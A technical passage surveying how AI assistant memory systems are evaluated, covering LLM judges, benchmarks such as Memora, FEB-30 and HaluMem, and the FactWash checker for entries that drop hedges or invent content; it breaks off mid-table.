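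Zhang and Ma used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the same model that accepted most of Penfield Labs' vague answers. Three people independently labelled 300 answers that it had graded, marking each one right or wrong, and the judge agreed with the majority on 96.7% (a kappa of 0.93). Agreement was lowest, at 92%, on questions about details such as who said something and when. Zhang and Ma chose the sample to include both answers the judge had accepted and answers it had rejected, so a judge that accepted too much could not do well just because most answers were correct.

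The people agreed much less with one another, with a kappa of 0.65. This is compatible with the judge matching their majority vote on 96.7% of answers, because a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. If each person was wrong about 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about 3% of the time, and the judge would have to be right about 99% of the time to match it that often. The people and the judge may also have made some of the same mistakes.

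Zhang and Ma then gave a second judge, a DeepSeek model, the same prompts. The two judges agreed on 87.8% of about 80,000 verdicts, so at least one of them was wrong on roughly one answer in eight. DeepSeek was stricter, accepting 25.5% of the answers, while the first judge accepted 29.9%. The choice of judge hardly changed the ranking of the systems. Of 60 comparisons between a memory method and a simple baseline, only five changed direction, and the gaps in those five were 2.3 points or less.

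High agreement between the judges would not have proved either of them right. Two judges that follow the same generous prompt could both accept "Meena works at one of the company's offices" when a person would reject it.

The MemArena judge can still be lenient about details. In a separate test of whether assistants protect private information, an assistant answering a question about a bank routing number revealed that someone had mentioned the number but gave no digits. The judge labelled this a correct disclosure, even though the instructions define a disclosure as an answer that contains the specific information. As in the LoCoMo audit, the judge accepted an answer that was on topic but lacked the required detail.

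The judge also reads only the conversations listed as evidence. If an answer includes a true detail from another conversation, the judge may treat it as invented. Real users' histories don't come with a list of the relevant conversations, so a developer would have to find them before using this method.

### Checking what the system should have forgotten

A single reference answer is also a poor way to test facts that change. Suppose Priya tells her assistant that Meena has moved from Lyon to Paris, then asks for help planning a July visit. The assistant suggests meeting at the Paris office but recommends a restaurant near "Meena's office in Lyon". A judge that looks for Paris will find it and may overlook the outdated reference to Lyon.

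Memora, a benchmark by Uddin and colleagues, therefore has two lists of yes-or-no criteria for each question. One covers the current facts that the answer must include, and the other covers the outdated or deleted facts it must leave out. Three models from different companies, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge each criterion separately, and the majority decides. A vague answer should score poorly because each required detail has its own criterion.

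The score for a question is:

score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − F))

Here P is the share of required facts the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts it leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of criteria.

Suppose the answer to Priya must mention Meena, the Paris office and July, and must not place Meena in Lyon. With three required facts and one outdated fact, λ is 1/4. The answer above includes all three required facts but also the outdated one, so it scores 1 − 1/4 × 1 = 75%. An answer that omits only July and doesn't place Meena in Lyon scores 67%. An empty answer scores zero, so a system can't benefit from saying nothing.

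The formula penalises an omission more than an outdated statement. With R required facts and O outdated ones, each omission lowers the score by 1/R, while each outdated statement lowers it by 1/(R + O). For Priya, the wrong city is worse than a missing month, so a developer may want to change the weights.

Even this mild penalty changed the ranking of memory systems. The table shows results for simulated one-month histories, summed over three tasks worth 100 points each.

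| System | Required facts only | Penalty for outdated facts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 112.8 | 28.4 | 84.4 |
| A-Mem | 112.0 | 29.5 | 82.5 |
| Nemori | 105.4 | 15.4 | 90.0 |

Nemori ranks last of the three systems when the judges look only for required facts, but first when outdated facts count against a system. Uddin and colleagues also read 25 failed recommendations and traced 16 of them to outdated memories. In one case, a user had switched from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system recommended a historical biography.

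The judges' verdicts matched human ones 88.3% of the time on average. The human annotators agreed with one another more often, with kappas of 0.86 to 0.90, or raw agreement of about 93% or more. Each question has several criteria, so an error rate of nearly 12% per criterion makes the judges much less likely to grade a whole question correctly. If the errors are independent, the judges get every criterion right about 54% of the time for questions about one-week histories, which average five criteria, and about 14% of the time for questions about three-month histories, which average 16.

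## Judging the contents of a memory store with FEB-30 and HaluMem

An assistant's answers don't reliably show what its memory store contains. Suppose Priya's store holds "Meena works at the Lyon office", dated April, and "Meena works at the Paris office", dated May. The system should have retired the first entry, but a strong model that sees both will probably use the dates and answer "Paris". A sound store can also lead to a wrong answer. If Priya asks whom she could stay with in France, her question shares few words with "Meena works at the Paris office", so the search may not return that entry and the assistant may reply that it knows of nobody.

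*WhenLoss* (2026) measured the second problem by searching for the names, dates and numbers in LongMemEval's reference answers. One method's full store held 70% of them, but the entries the method retrieved for the questions held 60%. A tester therefore has to check the store itself to find out what a system has stored.

### How FEB-30 follows a fact through a store

*Beyond Downstream QA* (Toma, de Kernier and colleagues, 2026) presents FEB-30, a benchmark of 30 sequences in which facts change over time. The researchers wrote each sequence of facts, then had language models write matching documents, so they know what the memory store should contain after every document.

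In one sequence, a customer runs a three-terabyte database on its own machines, considers two replacements, chooses one and starts to move the data. Each document contains only new information. The document that announces the choice doesn't repeat the size of the database, so the system has to remember it.

Six models from five providers took turns writing the documents, to imitate authors with different styles. For the ten hardest sequences, they inserted the facts into real meeting summaries and emails on unrelated subjects. Three other models had to agree that each document conveyed all the intended facts, added no others and read naturally. People then reviewed the documents and corrected the content of 11%.

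After each document, the tester calculates the store's coverage:

coverage = (expected facts that at least one entry supports) / (all facts expected at that step)

The store score for a sequence is its average coverage over the steps. The database sequence has four steps, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 expected facts. If the store covers 2, 2, 3 and 4 of them, the score is the average of 100%, 67%, 60% and 57%, which is 71%.

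To decide whether an entry supports a fact, the method first compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the similarity is above 0.8, an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, checks the match. The method needs a judge because two texts can be similar without one supporting the other. For example, "The Lyon office will close" and "The Lyon office will not close" may well score above 0.8. But an entry that supports a fact in very different words may score below 0.8, and then the judge never checks it. Toma and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

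The judge gets a numbered list of entries and one expected fact. It must name the entry that matches best and answer "yes", "partial" or "no", which earn 1, 0.5 and 0 points. The half points make the store score hard to interpret. Toma and colleagues define the miss rate as the complement of coverage, so the miss rate and the store score should add up to about 100%, but they are reported as 71.4% and 60.6%. In one sequence, the system missed every fact and still scored 37.5%, presumably through half points. Half points can't explain the whole mismatch, though, because two sequences with perfect store scores have miss rates of 11% and 17%. If the miss rate is the better measure, the store fully covered only about 29% of the expected facts.

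Toma and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity threshold and the LLM judge may add noise to the scores. Humans reviewed the documents, but the paper reports no comparison of the judge's verdicts with human verdicts.

### The gap between store scores and answer scores

Toma and colleagues tested a memory system that works much like Mem0. After the last document in each sequence, the system also answered a question, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answer with the same three marks. The table shows averages over eleven runs.

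| What the sequences test | Store score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty memory that still permits right answers | 82.2% | 54.5% |
| Facts that are hard to retrieve | 60.3% | 50.9% |
| Choosing the right memory operation | 70.8% | 48.9% |
| Merging several observations | 52.8% | 49.2% |
| Change over time | 59.3% | 47.3% |
| Documents by several authors | 41.5% | 41.8% |
| All 30 sequences | 60.6% | 48.8% |

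The two scores for a single sequence differed by 16.8 points on average, regardless of direction. In 44% of cases, they differed by more than 15 points, which Toma and colleagues count as a meaningful disagreement. When the researchers repeated the test with a simpler version of the system, an earlier set of documents and a newer underlying model, the average gap stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 points.

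Some of this gap comes from how the answers were graded. In 16 of the 30 sequences, the answer score was exactly 50% in all eleven runs, which suggests the judge marked a single long answer "partial" every time. A store that covers two thirds of the facts is then counted as differing "meaningfully" from an answer scored 50%, though that answer may also contain two thirds of them. The scores also refer to different times, since the answer depends on the store after the last document, while the store score averages over every step. Coverage tended to be lower at later steps. A fairer comparison would use only the final store and grade each part of the answer separately.

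In FEB-30, the answer score was more than five points above the store score in only three sequences. The store score was higher by that margin far more often. FEB-30 is therefore better evidence that systems fail to use what they have stored than that a strong model can hide a faulty store, the risk Toma and colleagues warn about.

The 20% figure in the paper's abstract comes from another test and measures how often the system chose the expected operation for a new piece of information. The operations include creating an entry, updating one, confirming one and replacing one that is no longer true. Choosing the wrong operation doesn't always spoil the store's contents. In the sequences about change over time, the system chose the expected operation 0.4% of the time, yet it changed the store at 91% of the steps where it should have, and its coverage was 59%. Toma and colleagues believe that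 it often created a new entry when it should have updated an old one. It also altered the store at 22% of the steps where a document merely confirmed a known fact, and no test based on answers would have revealed either error.

### How HaluMem scores extraction and updates

HaluMem, by Chen and colleagues, compared stored entries with expected ones before FEB-30, which Toma and colleagues describe as the first benchmark designed to evaluate memory from the inside. HaluMem is also much larger than FEB-30 and closer to everyday chat. Its simulated users have changing jobs, health and tastes, and its conversations come with 14,948 annotated facts, called memory points. Of these, 3,122 update an earlier fact and 2,648 are distractors, which are false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant congratulates a user on the support of her friends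 Linda and Mark, although the friends she names are Linda and Joseph.

The tester feeds the conversations to the memory system one session at a time and scores it after each session. The judge, GPT-4o, has a separate prompt for each of these checks:

- **Extraction, expected facts:** Do the entries from this session cover the memory point? The judge gives two points for full coverage, one for partial coverage and none if the fact is missing or wrong.
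- **Extraction, stored entries:** Does the conversation or the list of memory points support each entry? The scale is the same, and any unsupported detail rules out full marks.
- **Updating:** Do the ten most relevant entries contain the new version of a changed fact? The judge labels the update correct, hallucinated, omitted or "other".

The table shows results for five systems, in percent. The first figure in each cell is for HaluMem-Medium, which has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The second is for HaluMem-Long, which adds unrelated questions about general knowledge and mathematics to bring the total to a million.

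| System | Expected facts found | Accuracy of entries | Updates correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 / 81.9 | 59.6 / 43.8 | 62.1 / 65.3 | 67.2 / 64.4 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 / 3.2 | 60.9 / 46.0 | 25.5 / 1.5 | 53.0 / 28.1 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 / 53.0 | 60.8 / 29.7 | 16.4 / 17.0 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Memobase | 14.6 / 6.2 | 32.3 / 25.6 | 5.2 / 4.1 | 35.3 / 33.6 |
| Zep | not tested | not tested | 47.3 / 37.4 | 55.5 / 50.2 |

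Zep has no function that returns all the entries from one session, so Chen and colleagues could not test its extraction. Several of these researchers also helped develop MemOS, the system with the best results.

On the long version, Mem0 stored 3% of the expected facts but answered 28% of the questions correctly, which shows how little an answer score can reveal about a store. A likely reason for the gap is that 828 of the 3,467 questions (24%) are about things the user never mentioned, so the right answer is that the system doesn't know, and a system with an empty store can give that answer. Mem0 also ignored 88% of the distractors, more than any other system in the table, but a system that stores almost nothing will store few false details.

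Two of HaluMem's summary measures need careful interpretation. The first is an F1 score for extraction, which combines the share of expected facts found with the accuracy of the entries. The accuracy part counts only entries about subjects on the list of memory points, so an invented entry about anything else doesn't lower the score. On the medium version, MemOS has an F1 of 79.7%, but it would be 66% if accuracy were measured over all its entries.

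The second measure is a weighted version of the share of facts found, in which important facts count for more. Mem0's score rises from 42.9% unweighted to 65.0% weighted, and Chen and colleagues take such increases as a sign that systems prioritise important facts. But the weighted version also gives half credit for partial coverage, which the unweighted version doesn't, so this may explain some of the increase.

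Omissions were by far the most common failure in updating. Fewer than 2% of updates contained a wrong new version. Chen and colleagues caution against reading this as a strength, because a system that never stored the original fact usually has nothing to update.

Newer systems do much better. *MemReader* (2026) reports a system that found 96.6% of the expected facts on HaluMem-Medium and made 94.6% of the updates correctly. In *Beyond Static Summarization*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks its entries against the conversation before storing them. It found 81.4% of the facts, and its entries on the expected subjects were 94.7% accurate, compared with 86.3% for MemOS. But in both papers, MemOS had a higher answer score than these systems. In Yang and colleagues' results, MemOS answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, while their system answered 63.4% correctly.

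Chen and colleagues did more human checking than Toma and colleagues, but neither group checked the judge. Eight annotators read 700 sessions, more than half of the medium version, and found 95.7% of the memory points and questions correct. This supports the list of expected facts, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4o is right when it decides whether a store covers one of them. Every figure in the table depends on those decisions.

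### Facts that need two entries

Before Meena's move, the entries "Priya's sister is Meena" and "Meena works at the Lyon office" in Priya's store together support the fact "Priya's sister works at the Lyon office", but neither supports it alone. FEB-30's formula requires a single entry that supports the fact, so the fact counts as missing. Because the prompt makes the judge pick one entry, the judge might give the fact a half mark at best.

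*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proves that this flaw affects any checker that, like MiniCheck, scores each piece of evidence separately and keeps the highest score, as long as no piece passes the threshold alone. The proof concerns memory entries checked against a conversation, but the same reasoning applies when the evidence is a memory store. A better model would not help, because it would correctly judge that neither of Priya's entries is enough by itself. The proof doesn't apply to a checker that reads the pieces together.

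Like FEB-30, the coverage prompt in *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) requires at least one retrieved entry to state the expected fact explicitly. HaluMem's prompt is better in this respect because it allows "one or more items" to cover a fact together. But its judge sees only the entries from the current session. If Priya named her sister in March and mentioned Meena's office in April, the judge would never see the two entries together.

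The flaw may affect FEB-30's conclusions. On the easiest sequences, the system kept about 10 entries and had a miss rate of 54%. On the hardest, it kept 22 and had a miss rate of 86%. Toma and colleagues conclude that the system loses facts because it breaks knowledge into fragments. But some of those facts may still be in the store, spread over several entries that the judge never combined. Extraction probably also failed more often on the harder documents, which state facts less directly. These causes can't be separated using the published figures.

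The stricter test, which requires a single entry to support the whole fact, is reasonable because an assistant usually sees only the few entries that a search returns, and a fact in one entry is easier to find than a fact spread over two. But a tester who wants to know whether the system has lost a fact needs the looser test, which allows entries to be combined. Otherwise, a fact spread over two entries would be counted as lost even though it is still in the store.

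### A judge that reads the whole store

Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, used a judge that avoids the problem. They tested a health coach's memory system on conversations with 26 patients, which combined real coaching messages with synthetic sessions about medical matters. For each of 951 expected facts, GPT-4o received all the patient's memory entries as they stood just after the patient mentioned the fact. The prompt includes the instruction "Look across ALL memories in combination, not just a single one". With Priya's store, this judge should find that the fact about her sister is fully covered.

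The judge found 25% of the expected facts fully covered, 45% partly covered and 30% missing. The headline figure of about 71% counts partial matches as successes. Pugh and colleagues say partial matches typically arise because the system keeps only the current state of a changing fact, such as the latest step goal. The judge read the store right after each statement, so later changes can't have caused the losses. But the system may have dropped details as it merged the new statement into an existing entry.

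One such loss was dangerous. A patient said that a peanut butter bar looked good and that they had no major allergies, but their medical record listed a peanut allergy. The memory system stored only that the patient was considering a snack such as a protein bar, so the component that compares memories with medical records had no conflict to find. That component detected 84% of the planted discrepancies when given the expected facts, but 71% when given the memory system's own entries.

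Two health practitioners rated 104 of the expected facts and found none inaccurate. As with HaluMem, this review checked the expected facts but not the judge's verdicts.

*IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), which tested assistants that answer questions about building projects, is a rare example of a paper that checked its memory judge. An expert independently graded 40 tasks and agreed with the judge's overall verdict on memory every time. With a sample of 40, the judge could still be wrong about 7% of the time. Its task was also easier than searching a whole store, because it was given only the entries retrieved for one question.

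Reading everything was practical for Pugh and colleagues because their system stored only 408 entries for 26 patients, or about 16 each. On HaluMem-Medium, MemOS extracted about 3,600 entries per user. The next table shows what it would cost to check every expected fact once against each final store, assuming 25 tokens per entry.

| Per user | Health coach | MemOS on HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
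| Entries | 16 | 3,600 |
| Tokens read for each fact | 400 | 90,000 |
| Expected facts | 37 | 615 |
| Tokens read in total | 15,000 | 55 million |

The number of entries and the number of expected facts both grow with the conversation, so doubling the history roughly quadruples how much the judge has to read. Checking after every session, as HaluMem does, multiplies that amount again. Testing every pair of entries would take even more reading, since 3,600 entries make about 6.5 million pairs, and it would still miss facts that need three entries.

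Giving the judge the whole store can also make its verdicts less accurate. In the FActScore experiments, irrelevant passages sometimes led the judge to a wrong verdict, and nearly all of a large store is irrelevant to any one fact. A judge that combines entries can also combine the wrong ones. If the Meena at the Lyon office is Priya's colleague and not her sister, the two entries only appear to support the fact.

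Most testers therefore search the store first. In *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), the judge sees the ten entries most similar to the expected fact. The researchers check each fact at only a sample of sessions because checking at every session would be "prohibitively expensive". *EvalMem* (2026) warns that a weak search by the tester can make a stored fact look missing. Its method searches the same store in several ways, including by name, date, topic and keyword, and gives the judge the combined results.

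Similarity search is most likely to fail on facts that need several entries to support them. Suppose Meena is Priya's sister, and the store records that Meena works in the same office as Jules and that Jules works at the Lyon office. A search for "Priya's sister works at the Lyon office" should find the entry about Jules's office, because it mentions Lyon. The entry that connects Jules to Meena mentions neither a sister nor Lyon, so it could easily rank below dozens of others. A second search for the names found by the first would probably find it.

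A judge could read the whole store using fewer tokens if each prompt listed many expected facts instead of one. For the MemOS store, 20 facts per prompt would reduce the reading from 55 million tokens to about 3 million. None of these studies tested whether a judge is as accurate when it checks 20 facts at once.

### Outdated entries that still count as support

After Meena's move, Priya's store holds both the Lyon entry and the Paris entry. The expected fact is now "Meena works at the Paris office", and the Paris entry supports it, so coverage is 100%. Coverage would also be 100% if the system had removed the Lyon entry. Adding an entry cannot lower coverage, because the formula requires only that some entry support each expected fact. The same store would also pass if a tester checked the old fact by mistake.

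A judge that is given one entry at a time can't avoid this error, because it never has the correction and the outdated entry together. A judge given both can still make the error if its instructions tell it to overlook the conflict. In HaluMem's check for expected facts, a judge that finds conflicting entries must give the "best possible coverage score" and mention the conflict only in its explanation.

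This weakness suggests another explanation for FEB-30's most surprising result. Toma and colleagues designed the first group of sequences to produce errors in the store, such as an outdated fact or an unresolved contradiction. Yet that group had the highest store score, 82%. They conclude that the memory was much better than the answers suggested. But by their own measure, the system made only 51% of the changes these sequences required. The store may have contained both the right facts and the wrong ones, which would explain the high coverage and poor answers.

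HaluMem's written rule for updates is stricter. It counts an update as correct only if the system has also replaced the original entry or marked it as outdated. However, the labels for hallucinated and omitted updates don't clearly fit a store that has the right new entry but still keeps the old one. Such a case should be labeled "other", but the rates for correct, hallucinated and omitted updates add up to almost exactly 100% for every system. Either such cases hardly ever occurred or the judge gave them a different label, so the results don't show how common they are.

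Leftover entries affect answers. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes tests on software facts that had changed. An ordinary retrieval system kept both the old and the new values, and it answered between 15% and 40% of the questions with the outdated value, depending on the dataset. A system that removed outdated values before the search gave outdated answers at most 3% of the time.

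The simplest remedy is to check two lists. Besides the facts that the store should support, the tester writes down the facts that it should no longer support, much as Memora does for answers. For Priya, the second list would contain "Meena currently works at the Lyon office". The word "currently" matters because a store may legitimately record that she used to work there. The judge also needs the dates of the entries to tell which one is current.

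The first list is still needed because removing old entries can also remove facts that should stay. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model reviewed the five closest entries whenever a new statement arrived, and kept, rewrote or deleted each one. Later searches found no version of 13% of the facts, because the model had deleted facts that the new statement didn't affect.

Other systems keep the old entry but mark it. In *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), each old entry points to the one that replaced it, which would let a judge ignore the old entry when checking current facts. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compares two ways of displaying the history on 81 questions about earlier values. A system that mentioned the old value in the text of the new entry answered 79 correctly, while one that displayed the old and new versions as separate dated records answered 72. For Priya,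 the better format would be a single entry, "Meena works at the Paris office; until May she worked in Lyon".

Even a system that replaces facts carefully can lose a true one if it misjudges which facts conflict. In the same study, a system stored a permanent allergy as the user's current state of health. When the user later caught a cold, the system replaced the allergy with the cold.

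## Checking a memory entry against the conversation it came from with FactWash

A memory store can contain every expected fact, with nothing out of date, and still misstate what the user said. Checking each entry against the conversation it came from can reveal such errors. HaluMem measures the accuracy of entries this way. FactWash, an open-source program that Kwon released in August 2026, also checks entries this way, before a system stores them.

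### How an entry loses its hedge

Priya's entry "The Lyon office closes in June" drops the facts that the closure was only a possibility and that she heard about it from someone else. Kwon calls this kind of change factwashing.

A fact-by-fact score can miss the change because its list of facts comes from the entry. A model might split this entry into "The Lyon office will close" and "The closure is in June". The list can't include "Someone told Priya", because the entry no longer contains it. A judge that only looks for a June closure in the conversation will accept both facts, which gives the entry a factual precision of 100%.

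Losing the hedge seems to affect an agent's behaviour more than losing the attribution. In *Manufactured Confidence*, five models read a false memory that Alice was an administrator, then decided on requests for access. When the memory was a flat statement, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference for four of the five. With "probably" instead, wrong grants fell to between 0% and 40%. An assistant might therefore still treat "Someone told Priya that the Lyon office closes in June" as settled. The attribution still matters because Priya can't ask for details if nobody knows who told her.

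The same experiments tested Mem0 and LangMem. Both turned a hedged remark into a confident statement in all ten constructed cases, while a store that kept the original words never did.

### Seven rules and an "uncheckable" verdict

FactWash's basic version uses word lists and arithmetic instead of a language model. For each sentence in an entry, it finds the source sentence that shares the most content words, then runs seven checks. The examples here are invented.

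| Check | Source | Faulty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Meena isn't moving | Meena is moving |
| Condition | Meena will move if the office closes | Meena will move |
| Hedge | The office might close | The office will close |
| Attribution | Someone told me the office will close | The office will close |
| Time | Meena works in Paris from June | Meena works in Paris |
| Missing inputs | Rent is €900 and bills are €200, so €1,100 in all | Housing costs €1,100 |
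| Broken total | Rent is €900 and bills are €200, so €1,100 in all | Rent is €900, and the total is €1,100 |

The hedge check also looks at the sentences on either side of the matching one, because people often add their doubts afterwards ("Not sure though"). The polarity and attribution checks look only at the matching sentence, because a "not" in a neighbouring sentence caused false alarms when they covered more text.

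An entry can pass, pass with flags, need rewriting or be unfit to store. If no source sentence matches it, the verdict is "uncheckable". Kwon recommends keeping such entries but recording them as unverified. When FactWash scores a whole memory system, it reports the share of uncheckable entries beside the share it flagged. Otherwise, a system that paraphrases heavily could look accurate simply because the rules had nothing to compare.

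The word lists work much better for some checks than for others, because English has few common ways to say "not" but many ways to express doubt. On sentences that other researchers had labelled, the lists found 94% of negations, 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. Kwon tried adding forty terms to catch a set of unusual phrasings. The share caught rose from 25% to 92% on that set, but was only 14% on a similar set written later.

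An optional language model, which Kwon calls the witness, can recognise wording that the lists lack. It processes one sentence at a time and labels whether the sentence expresses doubt or attributes the claim to someone. It must quote the words it relied on, and the program discards the answer if those words aren't in the sentence. The model never compares the two texts or decides whether to store the entry. On 200 sentences for each task, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 79% of hedges, compared with 62% for the word list. For attributions, the figures were 60% and 45%. The model's precision was about the same as the list's.

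In the released program, the witness can only make a verdict milder, so it can remove false alarms but can't find errors that the rules missed. Kwon also tried letting it add flags. It then caught many more errors in text written to defeat the word lists, but all three flags it added on real entries were wrong.

### Rules against LLM judges

Kwon then compared the rules with the simpler method of giving an LLM judge both texts. The judge answered the same question as the human labeller, which was whether the memory would mislead a later reader. In this table, precision is the share of flagged entries that were bad, and recall is the share of bad entries that the checker flagged.

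| Entries | Checker | Precision | Recall | Bad entries found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 real | Rules | 0.73 | 0.95 | 19 of 20 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 6 of 20 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 10 of 20 |
| 46 adversarial | Rules | 1.00 | 0.58 | 15 of 26 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 24 of 26 |

On the real entries, the rules missed one bad entry and raised seven false alarms, while Sonnet missed ten bad entries and raised one false alarm. Balanced accuracy was 83% for the rules, 73% for Sonnet and 65% for Haiku.

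The judges' explanations suggest that they did badly on real entries because they were checking whether the claim had survived. When they accepted a bad entry, they gave reasons such as "the memory accurately captures the core fact". They did notice when an entry dropped a conspicuous marker in the source, such as "rumor has it". The judge had the advantage on the adversarial entries because their wording was chosen to be absent from the word lists, but a language model can still understand it. Priya's closure entry is more like the real ones, because it is plausible and differs from her words only slightly.

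These results come from one author, who built the tool, and the samples are small. With only 20 bad entries, Sonnet's true recall could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The comparison also favours the rules, because Kwon had used the same collection of entries to set the rules' matching threshold. Kwon acknowledges that another prompt might do better. Kwon's prompt doesn't mention certainty, so an obvious alternative would be to ask whether the conversation supports the claim with the same degree of certainty.

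### Entries with invented content

Lost hedges may not be the main problem in every memory store. Kwon had a language model extract memory entries from Enron's business emails and labelled 101 of them without seeing FactWash's verdicts. Of the 94 usable entries, 29 were bad. Only two of these had lost a hedge or something similar, and the other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. One entry read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", but the email's sender had only asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report.

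The mix was very different in conversations constructed to contain hearsay, where 11 of 20 bad entries had lost a hedge, an attribution or something similar. On the emails, only about a third of the entries that FactWash flagged were bad, because dropping a hedge from an undisputed claim usually did no harm. These labels are also somewhat unreliable. When Kwon relabelled 40 entries without seeing the earlier labels, only 28 matched.

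*MemGuard* (2026) separates invention from inferences that go too far. If a user never mentions a job and the store contains "User is a senior PM at Google", the entry is invented. If the user says "I've been stressed at work lately" and the store contains "User has anxiety disorder", the entry exaggerates what the user said. An exaggeration is probably harder for a judge to catch because the conversation contains a related passage.

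FactWash's seven rules can't detect invented content, so Kwon added an optional LLM detector that checks whether the source supports each sentence of an entry. It must quote the source for every verdict, and when the verdict is "unsupported", it quotes the closest passage. It found 8 of the 27 entries with wrong, invented or inferred content (30%), and 6 of its 14 flags were false alarms. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but at 30% the detector would leave most such entries in the store.

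When Kwon ran the detector on 13 entries written by Mem0, it flagged eight. Five of those flags were for replacing words like "yesterday" with a date, which a good memory system should do. A judge needs the date of the message to check such an entry. Two entries contained invented dates. In one, a rumour that Alice now had administrator access became "Alice was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026".

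Other researchers have also used LLM judges to decide which facts to store in memory. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a judge score each new fact five times, from 0 to 1, on how well the context supported it. The system stored the fact if the average was at least 0.7. Half the test facts had one altered detail, such as "Germany" instead of "Sweden". The table below shows the share of altered facts caught, derived from the published figures.

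| Source of the facts | Correct facts kept | Altered facts caught | Altered facts among those stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | 100% | 99% | 1.2% |
| LoCoMo conversations | 58% | 70% | 34.1% |
| Multi-Session Chat conversations | 93% | 46% | 36.7% |

The judge was almost perfect on easy text, but in both sets of real conversations more than a third of the stored test facts were still wrong. Asking the judge five times evens out random variation but can't correct a mistake it makes every time. In the conversation tests, the judge compared each fact with memories retrieved from the store rather than the whole conversation, so some errors may come from poor retrieval.

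The system by Yang and colleagues repairs an entry that contains a wrong detail instead of rejecting the whole entry. An entailment model compares each entry with the most relevant message in the conversation. If the message doesn't entail the entry, the system splits the entry into atomic facts and checks each one. A language model then corrects or discards the facts that fail. But a check against a single message can miss a doubt that the user expressed in the next one.

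### Checking merged entries

A faithful entry can still lose information later, when the system merges it with others to save space. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, describe a system that has a judge check each merge first. One model writes the merged entry, and a smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, compares it with the originals using three prompts:

- **Strict comparison:** Can a reader recover every fact, name, number, date and relation from the merged entry?
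- **Checklist:** Does each item in each original entry survive?
- **Search for a loss:** Can the judge find any detail, including a qualifier such as "might", that has disappeared?

Two of the three verdicts must be "lossless", or all three if one of the original entries has already helped answer questions. The merged text must also be at least 10% shorter and keep at least 45% of the originals' content words, so that a search can still find it. In one example, two prompts approved a merger of greetings and small talk, but the merged text kept only 28% of the words, so the system kept the originals.

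Anand and colleagues compared 100 merges that passed these checks with 100 unchecked ones. A different model, Mistral 7B, looked for lost information.

| | Checked merges | Unchecked merges |
|---|---|---|
| Merges with a loss, according to Mistral | 0 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Test questions that became unanswerable | 3 of 1,120 | 24 of 1,120 |

Mistral found no losses in 100 merges, but the true loss rate could still be almost 3% even if all its verdicts were right. No person checked them. Three questions became unanswerable, so Mistral may have missed a loss, or the merges may have made some facts harder to retrieve.

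The vote may also be too lenient. In a trial with two stores, the system accepted four merges when two votes were enough and none when all three prompts had to agree, so one prompt must have objected to each of the four. The objections may have been mistaken, but Anand and colleagues don't report whether anyone examined them. Caution also limits the space saved, since 100 checked merges made the stores only 1.4% smaller. A more aggressive method without checks saved 7.2%, but Mistral found losses in 385 of its 615 operations.

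All three prompts have the judge check the merged entry for missing information but not for added information, so an invented detail could pass. The judge also receives only the entries, not the original conversation, so a perfect merge would preserve the mistake in "The Lyon office closes in June."

### Recovering facts from compressed text

*MemFolder* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) tests compressed entries by asking questions about them. A model lists the facts in a group of entries and writes a question and expected answer for each. Another model rewrites the group in a compact notation. A "blind" reader then answers the questions using only the compressed text, and a judge compares its answers with the expected ones. If an important fact is missing, the system tries again, up to three times.

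Comparing the reader's answers with expected answers is necessary because a reader can hide the loss of a fact by giving a different one. In one example, the compressed text had lost the fact that a user valued counselling and support groups. When asked what the user valued, the reader answered "sharing stories and giving others hope", which was in the text but answered another question, and the judge caught the mistake.

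The reader can also miss a fact that is present. In the same round, it answered "unknown" to the question about sharing stories, although the text contained the answer. It answered correctly in the next round, although that line had not changed. This kind of error only causes an extra attempt, but marking a missing fact as present loses information. In another published example, one entry said that a user was grateful for sharing their journey and helping others. The final text mentioned neither, yet the system marked all four facts in the group as recovered. The question about that entry may have covered only part of it.

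Liu and colleagues don't report how often either error occurs, but they show that the check helps overall. Without it, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 56.6% to 54.7% on LoCoMo and from 51.8% to 50.4% on LongMemEval. If no attempt recovers every important fact, the system usually saves the best attempt anyway, so entries that failed the check can still be stored.

The method could easily miss a lost hedge. If the question is "When does the Lyon office close?" and the expected answer is "June", the compressed text passes with or without "might". The notation has a symbol for uncertainty, but the check detects its omission only if a question asks how certain the closure is.

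### Storing certainty in its own field

A developer can make hedges harder to lose instead of looking for lost ones afterwards. *Explicit, Not Longer* tested a format with separate labelled fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and its date. Priya's entry would have "The Lyon office will close in June" as the claim, "someone told Priya" as the source and "rumour" as the certainty.

The experiment used 60 claims, each written once with labelled fields and once with the same information in brackets after the claim. A model then compressed them together with unrelated notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty in 30% of cases with fields and 14% with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. The word limits were very tight, so much of the loss came from dropping whole claims. These are Haiku's results when it had to fit eight notes into 25 words:

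| Format | Uncertainty kept | Stored as plain fact | Claim dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
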